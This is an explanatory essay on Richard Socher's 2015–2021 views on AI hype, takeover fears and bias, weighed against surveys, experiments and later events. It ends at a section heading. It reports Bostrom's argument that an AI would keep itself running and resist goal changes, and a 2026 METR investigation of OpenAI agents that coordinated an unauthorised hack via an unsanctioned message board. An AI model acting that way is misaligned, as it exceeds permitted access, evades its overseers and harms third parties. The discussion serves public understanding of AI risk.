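# Richard Socher's public views on AI hype and risk, 2015–2021

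## Socher's career and the AI debate of the time

Richard Socher is a German-born computer scientist and entrepreneur who was among the first to apply deep learning to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Between 2015 and 2021 he talked and wrote about AI for general audiences, first from his own startup, MetaMind, and then as chief scientist of the business software company Salesforce. He argued, with little change over those years, that AI was useful but oversold, that fears of it taking over had no scientific basis, and that the danger that deserved attention was biased data. In 2026 he runs Recursive Superintelligence, which the World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Socher* describes as "building self-improving AI to automate scientific discovery".

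### From Stanford to You.com

Socher studied computer science and linguistics in Germany and came to Stanford in 2009. In Potts and Yu's *Podcast episode* (2022), he told two Stanford interviewers what had bothered him about NLP when he entered the field: researchers' papers were almost entirely about their statistical models, but by his estimate they spent nearly 80% of their time on "features". These are the properties of a text that a person decides in advance the model should use.

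Deep learning drops that step. A neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, example by example, until the outputs are right, and the network learns its own features in the process. In Socher's illustration from image recognition, the early layers learn to detect edges, later ones corners, and the deepest ones something like a whole eye.

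Socher's recursive neural networks represented a whole sentence as a single list of numbers. They turned each word into a list, then used the same function repeatedly to merge neighbouring lists up the sentence's grammatical tree until only one remained. For about two weeks he believed he had invented the design. Then he searched the web and found that it dated from the 1980s, when researchers had tried it only on toy grammars of about ten words.

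NLP conferences rejected Socher's papers for years, and he recalled reviewers dismissing neural networks as a thing of the 1990s. This attitude grew out of earlier disappointments with neural networks and the field's "AI winters", periods in which funding and interest collapse after inflated expectations fail. The memory of these setbacks probably helps explain why researchers of this generation complained about hype even while their own methods were working. Machine learning researchers were more receptive to his work. He won an application paper award at one of their main conferences in 2011 and Stanford's prize for the best computer science thesis in 2014, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's *Richard Socher*.

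KDnuggets' *MetaMind Competes with IBM Watson Analytics and Microsoft Azure Machine Learning* (2015) introduced Socher as an incoming Princeton professor who had written his doctorate under Andrew Ng and Chris Manning, both prominent Stanford researchers. Large technology companies also wanted to hire him, but he said in *New Startup Sets Out to Bring Google-Style AI to the Masses* (2014) that he had turned down "some very, very attractive offers" because he wanted to build deep learning tools that anyone could use.

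MetaMind launched on 5 December 2014 with ten employees and $8 million from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. MetaMind (2014) named Socher as co-founder and chief technology officer in its launch announcement, and by October 2015 he was chief executive. The company sold software that sorted images and text into categories. Its proposed uses ranged from finding cancer in mammograms to working out a fair price for a car from photographs.

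Salesforce bought MetaMind on 4 April 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Socher wrote at the time that the deal would "further automate and personalize customer support, marketing automation, and many other business processes" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*). He became chief scientist and led more than 100 researchers and many hundreds of engineers, according to ZDNet's *You.com is taking on Google with AI, apps, privacy, and personalization*. He played a large part in creating Einstein, Salesforce's brand for its AI features. The work was often mundane. One application, for example, read customers' emails and flagged people who were upset or likely to buy.

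Socher told Potts and Yu in 2022 that his group had the most accurate language models, systems that predict the next word of a text, for several years. He recalled suggesting to his colleague Stephen Merity that they make one much larger and see what it could generate. Merity preferred working on new designs to engineering, and Socher, who says he lacked the conviction himself, dropped the idea. OpenAI then released GPT-2, which Socher described as the same idea, only "much, much larger". He was speaking in hindsight, but his account suggests that a leading specialist, close to the method that would transform his field, did not commit to it.

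Socher announced on 13 July 2020 that he was leaving Salesforce to start a company but would stay on as an adviser, as VentureBeat reported in *Richard Socher leaves Salesforce to start his own company* (2020). He founded You.com, a search engine, with Bryan McCann and unveiled it that December as a competitor to Google. Benioff invested in this company too, according to MediaPost's *Salesforce Founder Marc Benioff Behind Investment In New Search Engine*.

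### The warnings of 2014

In the five months before MetaMind launched, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking all warned the public that AI might end humanity.

The philosopher was Nick Bostrom of Oxford. His subject, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do; Bostrom's worry is that humans would stand in the same position towards a superintelligent machine. The reasoning behind the worry has two main parts, which Brundage (2015) lays out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book:

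- Intelligence and goals can vary independently. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want nothing except to count blades of grass.
- Very different goals call for similar means. Whatever an agent wants in the end, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goals from being altered and gathers resources.

Together, the two claims imply that a powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal is dangerous by default. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious or malicious, or on it arriving soon. Bostrom thought human-level AI had a fair chance of being developed by mid-century but might come much later, and he argued that the safety problem was hard enough to justify starting early.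 Brundage complained that many newspaper replies missed this point because they listed the failings of current AI as if that settled the matter.

Brundage reports several better objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental tools, so it can't be improved in any single place, and one project could not plausibly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into a technology reliably speeds it up. Brundage thought the book had not settled whether a sudden takeoff would happen, but had shown that ignoring the question was no longer reasonable.

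Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had recommended Bostrom's book, and he put the case more colourfully. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and called for international regulation, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He hedged his most repeated line, that AI is humanity's biggest existential threat. The quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) begins "If I were to guess" and contains a "probably", but the headline above it omits both.

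Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December, three days before the MetaMind launch. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps to design a better one. He said such an AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

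### Two meanings of "killer robots"

Newspapers used the phrase "killer robots" for all this, though campaigners use it for autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2017) describes as weapons that, once activated, would select and fire on targets without further human intervention. An open letter of July 2015 on such weapons gathered 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers, according to a count relayed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations to ban these weapons in a letter that the Future of Life Institute published under the heading *Killer robots* (2017).

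The other meaning, machines that turn on their makers, comes from films. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, does what an army built it to do, and needs neither goals of its own nor great intelligence. It belongs under misuse, the harm people do with AI on purpose, so showing that a robot rebellion is fantasy doesn't address whether a ban on autonomous weapons is a good idea. The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because Musk and Hawking signed the 2015 weapons letter and also warned about superintelligence.

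### Similar answers from Google and Montreal

In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger* quoted John Giannandrea, then head of AI at Google, giving nearly the same reply as Socher. "The real safety question, if you want to call it that," he said, was that systems trained on biased data will be biased. He saw "no technological basis as to why this is imminent at all", referring to a leap to superintelligence. That claim is about timing and is narrower than the headline. The phrase "killer robots", which here means the kind seen in films, is the magazine's and does not appear in Giannandrea's quoted remarks.

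Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a leading figure in deep learning, had answered similar questions in January 2016, in Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). He thought people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress. He said AI had been a disappointment for so many years that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name. He said a learning system does improve itself, but slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. He also blamed companies for telling a "nice little story" that AI is almost here and they are the ones who will deliver it.

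Bengio's list of worries differs from Giannandrea's. He put misuse first, naming bad military applications and manipulation through clever advertising, and then added the loss of jobs. When Knight asked whether the long-run consequences were still worth thinking about now, Bengio said "Absolutely." So a researcher could reject the demon talk and still want the discussion to continue, which is a softer position than calling it a distraction, as Socher did in 2018.

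The agreement shows that Socher's view was respectable among people who built these systems, but it is weaker as independent confirmation. Giannandrea's employer sold AI services, and MIT Technology Review remarked that easy-to-use cloud tools gave him good reason to bring up bias. Bengio was a professor, but MetaMind listed him as an adviser in 2014 and published his praise.

### The record and its limits

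The texts that record what Socher said in these years vary greatly in quality. The best evidence of what he was willing to defend is the articles under his own name, mainly *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (2018), written for Fortune, and *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is* (2019), written for the World Economic Forum. Even these need some care. Salesforce put the 2019 article in its own newsroom, and its Australian blog later ran it under a new headline with altered wording. The World Economic Forum's page now gives Socher's title as founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a job he did not have in 2019, so a reader could easily take the article for his current opinion.

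Interviews come next, and full transcripts are the most useful because they keep the question with the answer. Most press interviews mix Socher's words with the reporter's. In October 2017, Adam Lashinsky of Fortune used his own labels when he placed Socher "firmly in the humanist camp" in a debate between "the humanists and the Terminators". Pressman and Lashinsky's *Why We Can Stop Worrying About AI Taking Over* (2017) quotes Socher as saying there was "no credible research path, currently" towards AI that sets its own goals and goes crazy. The headline omits "currently", which is an important qualification. Fortune also ran the item under a much more modest title, *Why at Least One AI Expert Isn't Worried About AI Taking Over* (2017). Even the quotations may not be exact, since the two versions differ by a word in their quoted description of his research field.

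Paraphrase is weaker evidence still. A reporter for CIO, an Australian trade publication, opened her article on a panel at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference by attributing to the whole panel the view that bias is the biggest ethical challenge facing AI. That ranking appears only in her own sentences; Socher's quoted remarks explain how bias gets from old loan decisions into a new algorithm. A note at the end discloses that she travelled as Salesforce's guest. Salesforce's own press pages are the weakest evidence. Its write-up of his session in Guangzhou, China, titled "Why We Should All Stop Worrying and Learn to Love AI", set a few chosen quotations about bias beside a recommendation of the company's online training courses.

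The same caution applies to more sensational terms. A headline that has Socher dismissing "evil robots" may well be the outlet's wording. A search of his articles and interviews from the period found no case of him using "killer robots". In 2018 he wrote of "robot uprisings", meaning the kind seen in films, and the article does not discuss autonomous weapons.

From April 2016 until he left in 2020, Socher spoke as an executive of a company that was selling AI to businesses, and before that he had a startup to sell. Reassuring the public that AI will not turn on them serves such a company's interests. Warnings about bias serve those interests less well, although a careful vendor can offer to fix bias. Complaints about hype serve them least, so they deserve somewhat more credit as his own opinion. These incentives don't make his arguments wrong, and he was at least open about the difference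 between his audiences. In KDnuggets' *MetaMind Mastermind Richard Socher*, a transcript from October 2015, he said that at an academic conference you explain how and why a model works, while at a business conference "you get people excited about using your product".

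## What he said AI could and could not do

Socher gave his clearest account of AI's limits in the October 2015 interview with KDnuggets. MetaMind's website had a tool that let anyone train an image classifier by dragging pictures into a browser, and a journalist had used it to train one to tell cats from dogs. Her three cat pictures all showed the same grey cat on the same brown grass. If a user uploaded a picture of a dog on brown grass, the classifier would label it "cat".

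Training can settle on any rule that sorts the examples correctly. Here, both the shape of the animal and the colour of the ground sorted them correctly, and nothing in three pictures of one cat favoured the animal over the ground. "There's no magic," Socher said. "It doesn't know that you care about one specific object in the image."

He gave a second example, in which a user trains a classifier on pictures of cats and dogs, then uploads a picture of a kangaroo and expects a third answer. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog". A typical classifier computes a score for each label in its training data and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With scores c for cat and d for dog, the probability of "cat" is e^c / (e^c + e^d). If the kangaroo scores 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the output is "cat" with a probability of 0.88. Although this looks confident, it only means that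 "cat" fits better than "dog".

Socher liked the public demo because people could run into these failures themselves, which he said helped "to some degree with hype-busting". He was just as frank about the limits of his own stage demonstration, in which seven to ten photographs were enough to produce a classifier that recognised Teslas. It worked because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of a million images in a thousand categories, and needed only a small adjustment. He said that a classifier trained only on the outsides of cars would be "very confused" by a picture of an interior. Still, the demo was also advertising. When the interviewer asked whether the name MetaMind played on hype about brain-like machines, Socher did not deny this outright, but replied that "mind" was a fuzzier word than "brain".

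Shen (2018), in *Why Salesforce’s Chief Scientist Shut Down an AI Project*, reported that Salesforce employees had wanted to build a system that reads emotions from faces and planned to train it on stock photographs. Socher stopped the project "for now" because he expected the photographs to include very few happy old people, so the system would probably label old people as grumpy.

### Hype, but no new winter

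At a Bloomberg event on 22 June 2017, Socher said that hype about superintelligence was far ahead of the technology, but that no new AI winter would follow. According to VentureBeat, his reason was that "AI is now running in production". He said that search engines, social media and, increasingly, ordinary businesses used it every day and were "seeing great returns".

Socher thought companies could get good results from AI without any machine that surpassed human intelligence. Investors who fund AI because they expect a thinking machine may leave when it fails to arrive, but the field need not lose those who fund it because it already improves search results.

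Nine years later, no AI winter has come. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Anthropic, a leading AI developer, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

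His forecast has held up better than the reason he gave for it. In 2017 he was thinking of returns from products such as search and social media, while much of the money in 2026 goes into general-purpose models and is a bet on future income. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter at $567 million and its future spending commitments at about $895 billion. Customers pay for AI on a scale not seen in earlier booms, but commitments of that size also depend on expectations, and failed expectations caused the earlier AI winters.

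### What he wanted businesses to use

In 2015 MetaMind's main business was building custom image classifiers. Socher had thought food recognition was gimmicky, but changed his mind because so many companies asked for it. Medical images were another market, though those customers needed software that ran on their own premises. About a decade later, in *What We Need to Unlearn from Classical AI, feat. Dr. Richard Socher*, he listed radiology, counting blood cells and sorting emails into service, sales and marketing among the early uses. He said that researchers in those days could not even get AI to understand the world, let alone generate anything powerful.

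At Salesforce he turned mostly to language, with products such as one that flagged upset customers in email. By the end of 2019 his main interest was speech. He said in Calcalist's *Awkward Silences Are the Current Obsession of Salesforce's Resident Genius* (2019) that far fewer companies could use computer vision, whereas every company talks to its customers, and many of those conversations are alike.

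He was specific about what didn't work yet:

- A voice assistant had to judge how long a pause should last before it spoke, which people do without thinking.
- Callers change their minds. Someone who rings to check an order may then want to alter it, and most systems worked like a branching multiple-choice form.
- The standard speech training data was "mostly nice, American English", so other accents caused trouble.

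Socher sorted AI into an "electricity" state and a "sci-fi" state. AI in the first state was already available, and companies only had to connect to it. For the time being, he placed full natural conversation, completely autonomous vehicles and an AI that could do everything a doctor does in the second. The division helped customers see what to buy, but it included no dates for when the "sci-fi" applications would become available.

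In a podcast episode released in September 2020 and transcribed as Weights & Biases' *Richard Socher — The Challenges of Making ML Work in the Real World*, Socher estimated that AI makes up only 5% to 20% of an AI product. The rest is ordinary but hard software engineering, such as security, privacy and handling heavy traffic. For instance, a company may have to work out whether it must retrain a model when a European user asks it to delete a photograph the model learned from, or whether a regulator's approval of a medical classifier still holds after an update.

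He also admitted he had been wrong to think that a chatbot should learn everything from data. He was surprised how often real products still needed hand-written rules. Companies wanted to change a procedure overnight, or to have the chatbot ask a question that one country's law required but that wasn't in the training data. He preferred to keep a person involved in dealing with "fake news" too, according to O'Reilly's *Richard Socher on the future of deep learning*.

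### The call-centre forecast

Socher made his most testable prediction on CNBC, in a segment dated 4 June 2018, and Salesforce (2018) published his words the next day. He said that "in the next five years or so", meaning by about mid-2023, an algorithm would probably answer the "simple kinds of questions" people asked when they rang a service centre, and a human might step in only for really complex cases.

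Nobody appears to have counted what share of simple calls algorithms now answer worldwide, so employment has to serve as an indirect measure. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, tracks the number of call-centre workers since 2009. The number was still growing at Socher's deadline, peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3%. Of 70 quarterly readings, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

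AI is a plausible cause. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Revelio Labs also compared call centres in middle-income countries with other office work there. The two moved together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while the other office jobs kept growing, whereas a general slump would have hit both. Employers expect much larger savings than the figures show so far. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%.

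The Philippine outsourcing industry, however, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes information technology and other business services, so call-centre jobs could still be falling. One explanation, offered by the economist Emma Harrington in Fortune (2026), is that when AI makes language easier to trade, companies can also trade labour across borders more easily. Automation in a rich country could then go together with more hiring in a poorer one.

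Socher seems to have predicted the right change but expected it too soon. A workforce still growing in 2023 would be hard to explain if algorithms had taken over most simple calls by then, unless cheaper service had brought in many more calls. In November 2019 he told Calcalist that AI's biggest impact "in the next year or two" would be in service, which was also too early. But he also said there that AI would automate service only "to some degree" and would make help available outside office hours, which does not eliminate jobs.

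### Jobs

Socher said less about what his forecast for call centres would mean for the people who work in them. In his 2018 article for Fortune, he described the fear of AI as one of a series of worries about technology and work going back to the Industrial Revolution. On 29 November 2018 he spoke at the Fortune Global Tech Forum in Guangzhou. Salesforce reported that the session covered good and bad effects on jobs and new opportunities from automation, but did not quote him on either. The remark about employment that Shen recorded there was about hiring. If a company has racist or sexist hiring managers, Socher said, an algorithm trained on their decisions will pick up their bias. Amazon had just abandoned a recruiting system that favoured men.

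His fullest statement is in TechRadar's *Salesforce*, an interview from Salesforce's 2019 Dreamforce conference. He expected automation of most repetitive jobs to keep growing over "the next couple of decades", but said that "AI will never replace people fully". He said it would rarely remove a whole job category or automate a whole industry, and would usually "layer on top" of what people do.

The call-centre figures fit that picture so far, since a fall of 5.3% is far from the end of an occupation. But many people can still lose their jobs in an occupation that survives. According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The harm can also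 fall on people who never get hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on American work may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

A more optimistic claim attributed to Socher deserves little weight. Natural Intelligence's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Bright*, the page for an undated podcast with him, says that the efficiencies of AI "may lead to upwards of 85% new job opportunities". The wording is the host's, and the page does not explain what the percentage measures.

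On the 2020 podcast, Socher called economic inequality the biggest problem in the world and described his group's AI Economist project. In its simulated economy, simple agents collected wood and stone, traded, built houses and tried to get rich, while a second AI set their taxes and subsidies. The second AI learned to maximise productivity × (1 − G), where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Socher admitted that the simulation was not realistic. He hoped that a politician who promised to help the middle class would one day have to explain why a proposed tax plan differed so much from the simulation's.

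### Ten language tasks for one model

Despite this caution, Socher was not a sceptic about progress. His most ambitious research aim was to build a single model for all of NLP, at a time when researchers normally built a separate one for each task. He described an early form of this idea to KDnuggets in 2015, saying that any language task can be posed as a question about a text. He called this "an almost trivial insight" that you might have over drinks at a conference, and said it becomes interesting only once somebody builds a model general enough to use it.

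*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), with Socher as last author, presented a single model for ten language tasks. It used ten existing datasets, with every example rewritten as a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" For sentiment, the context is a film review and the question asks whether it is positive or negative. The model has no separate parts for separate tasks, so it must infer the task from the question.

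It writes its answer one word at a time, and for each word it can draw on three places: a general vocabulary, the context and the question. The probability of a word w is

p(w) = γ·V(w) + (1 − γ)·(λ·C(w) + (1 − λ)·Q(w))

where V, C and Q are the probabilities of w according to the vocabulary, the context and the question. The weights γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and the model computes them afresh at every step. It learned without instruction to take German words from the vocabulary, to copy facts from the context and to copy labels such as "positive" from the question.

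Each task has a score from 0 to 100, so the maximum for all ten is 1,000. The table compares ten copies of the model, each trained on one task, with one copy trained on all ten.

| Task | Ten separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English–German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Summarising news | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72.8 | 69.2 |
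| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Working out who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Extracting kinds of facts not seen in training | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Tracking a restaurant booking dialogue | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Sum | 586.1 | 571.7 |

The joint model's total score is nearly as high as the combined scores of ten separate models. McCann and colleagues give no total for the separate models, because a user would still need some way of choosing between them. The joint model more than doubled the score for extracting new kinds of facts, which suggests that practice on many tasks helps with unfamiliar ones. But the paper's statement that it does "nearly as well or better" on each task is too generous, because the translation score fell by almost half and the database query score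 fell by 14 points.

The more important results came from data the model had never trained on. On a different collection of sentence pairs, it chose the right answer out of three 62% of the time. Its accuracy was 82.1% on Amazon reviews and 80.8% on Yelp reviews. Replacing "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry" reduced accuracy only slightly, because the model copied its answer from the words in the question.

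A plain-language question that tells a general model what to do is close to what people now call a prompt. The decathlon model differed from today's language models mainly in its training data. It learned from fewer than two million examples labelled with answers, and each new ability required another labelled dataset. A language model needs only ordinary text, which is available in enormous quantities. On the 2020 podcast, Socher said that question answering, dialogue and next-word prediction were interchangeable as general tasks, but acknowledged that starting from unlabelled text worked best. He thought, correctly, that a single model for all of NLP was "finally happening".

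### How far he thought it would go

Socher spoke even more boldly in an interview with Sanyam Bhutani for the technology site Hackernoon. The page has no date, but he calls the decathlon his team's "most recent work", so the interview is probably from the second half of 2018. Bhutani asked whether machine learning was overhyped. Socher answered that people had talked since the 1950s about AI that can "talk, walk and function as a human", and that it was only now becoming "a feasible reality in the next few years". He then warned that extrapolating breakthroughs "beyond their actual capability" creates confusion.

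The two halves of that answer are in tension. A machine that functions as a human within a few years is a bigger promise than most of the hype he complained about, and a year later he called full natural conversation science fiction. Perhaps he meant only that research had started to move in that direction. Machines can certainly talk now, but "function as a human" is too vague to check.

His comments on OpenAI's GPT models in 2020 were more careful. He told Weights & Biases that the models' paragraphs were better than almost anyone in the field had expected five or ten years earlier, but that after one or two paragraphs they repeated themselves and stopped making much sense. He attributed this to their training objective, predicting the next word, which leaves out the goals people usually have when they speak, such as persuading or learning. Later models write coherently at far greater length,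 in good part because developers greatly scaled up next-word prediction. But developers also added training that rewards useful or correct answers, so he was at least partly right that a new objective was needed.

He then said the next level of AI research would be to understand new objective functions and "actually allow AI to come up with its own objective function". He went back to discussing proteins without elaborating, and described the language model his group was training on sequences of amino acids. The remark is hard to reconcile with what he had been telling general audiences since 2017, that there was "no credible research path" to AI that sets its own goals. However, an objective function is a target for training and need not be a goal that a system pursues in the world.

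## Why he dismissed takeover fears and pointed to bias

Socher argued against takeover fears in three short texts over fifteen months. In October 2017 he told Fortune there was "no reason right now" to worry about "self-conscious AI algorithms that set their own goals and go crazy", because no credible research path led to them. In January 2018 he wrote in Fortune that no credible research supported the "doomsday scenarios", which he called "compelling fictions". In January 2019 he wrote for the World Economic Forum that a superintelligence "going rogue" was "science fiction and unsupported by any scientific research today".

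The texts contain three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others:

- No known research leads to AI that sets its own goals.
- Talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from harm that AI already does.
- Biased data is the harm that matters now.

### No research path to AI with its own goals

Socher's wording changed after 2017. At first he made the engineering point that nobody knew how to build such a machine. A specialist in deep learning was well placed to judge that, and he was probably right. The image classifiers and language models of the time did one job when someone ran them and then stopped. In the two signed articles he went further, writing that no research supported the fear at all. This claim is harder to defend, because philosophers and computer scientists had already published detailed arguments for the fear. Socher does not name Bostrom or answer his argument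 in any of the three texts.

All three statements are also limited to the present, with "currently" in the first and "today" in the other two, but the phrases "compelling fictions" and "science fiction" have no such limit. What researchers knew how to build in 2017 is weak evidence about what they would build ten years later, and no evidence that the later systems would be safe.

Socher repeated the point in an undated Salesforce interview, where he called Musk's worry "really unfounded". This time he pointed to the lack of a path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. At the Dreamforce conference in 2018 he said scientists could not yet even predict the steps needed to get there, according to CMO Australia's *Beware of AI inherent biases and take steps to correct them*. That was candid, but it is poor support for reassurance, because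 scientists who can't predict the steps can't say how many are left.

A year before the Fortune interview, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had replied to a similar argument in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. Because 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon, he concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself, and he did see a threat. He and Dafoe argued that a danger can be decades away and still need work now, and that nobody would dismiss climate change on Etzioni's grounds.

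Dafoe and Russell, like Bostrom, were worried about badly chosen goals, not about a machine that becomes conscious and turns malicious. They wrote that the risk comes from "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", whose effects people may be unable to reverse. Socher ruled out a machine that becomes self-conscious and picks its own goals, but their argument doesn't depend on such a machine.

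Dafoe and Russell's historical example is less convincing. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field. But they picked it because Rutherford was wrong, and plenty of other ideas that experts dismissed never worked.

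### What other researchers thought

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that gives a rough idea of how many researchers shared Socher's view. The team contacted all 1,634 authors from the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 answered. Dafoe co-wrote the survey, so it is not fully independent of the reply to Etzioni.

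Respondents gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes for humanity in a future where machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad", such as human extinction. After reading an excerpt from Russell's argument about the risks of highly advanced AI, 70% said the problem it described was at least moderately important, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field. Most respondents (63%) thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% thought it was more valuable.

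So the typical respondent thought the problem was real but could wait. They agreed with Socher about priorities but did not see the problem as "science fiction", and their view was closer to Bengio's than to Socher's.

The 5% is an opinion, and the same survey shows how much such opinions can change with the wording of a question. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents the nearly identical question of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the forecast was 122 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported more pessimistic figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, based on an earlier poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers, and by Dafoe and Russell's account more than half of those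 who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These surveys don't prove that AI is dangerous, but they make it difficult to say that only film-makers and Elon Musk took the danger seriously.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR examined how OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company, Hugging Face. The incident can't refute a statement about the state of research in 2017, but it shows, without settling whether AI systems are conscious, that they can take serious unauthorised action. Socher's old reassurance therefore doesn't apply to the systems of 2026. The incident doesn't show that machines have lasting goals of their own, let alone a wish to rule, but Dafoe and Russell's argument doesn't require either.

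The phrase "research path" has another problem. Neural language models and training by reward, two main ingredients of today's agents, both existed in 2017, so in hindsight there was a path of some kind, though hardly anyone recognised it.

### The distraction claim

In the 2018 article, Socher wrote that he had enjoyed *The Terminator* as a boy, but that such scenarios "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI". At Dreamforce that autumn, he called artificial general intelligence "a while off" and "a distraction to the actual ethical implications of what we do have", according to CMO Australia.

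He didn't originate the idea, and others have repeated it since. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie also argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that focusing on distant extinction may keep society from dealing with present dangers.

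The distraction claim depends on the previous claim that a takeover is fiction. If the risk is real, time spent on it isn't wasted, but spent on another problem. The distraction claim is therefore no reason to disbelieve the risk, though it does imply that people who hear about extinction will care less about everyday harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone. Everyone then rated the various risks.

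If Socher was right that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about extinction should have given these harms lower ratings than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups, and a negative difference fits his claim.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
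| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative result fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Of the positive results, only the 0.18 result remained significant after the same correction. The extinction stories did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

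This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that readers have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions. Socher wrote that the scenarios distract "us", and if he meant researchers, funders and lawmakers, what matters is grants, staff and hours of parliamentary time. Those can run out in a way that worry apparently doesn't, and a survey taken minutes after someone reads five headlines can't measure them. The experiments also date from 2024, when the public knew far more about AI than it did in 2018.

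The participants did share Socher's priorities. In every group, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and likewise argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, whereas nearer harms raise concern. That supports Socher on what to talk about, but it weakens the distraction claim, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues single out lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, but not bias.

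### Bias and the bank loan

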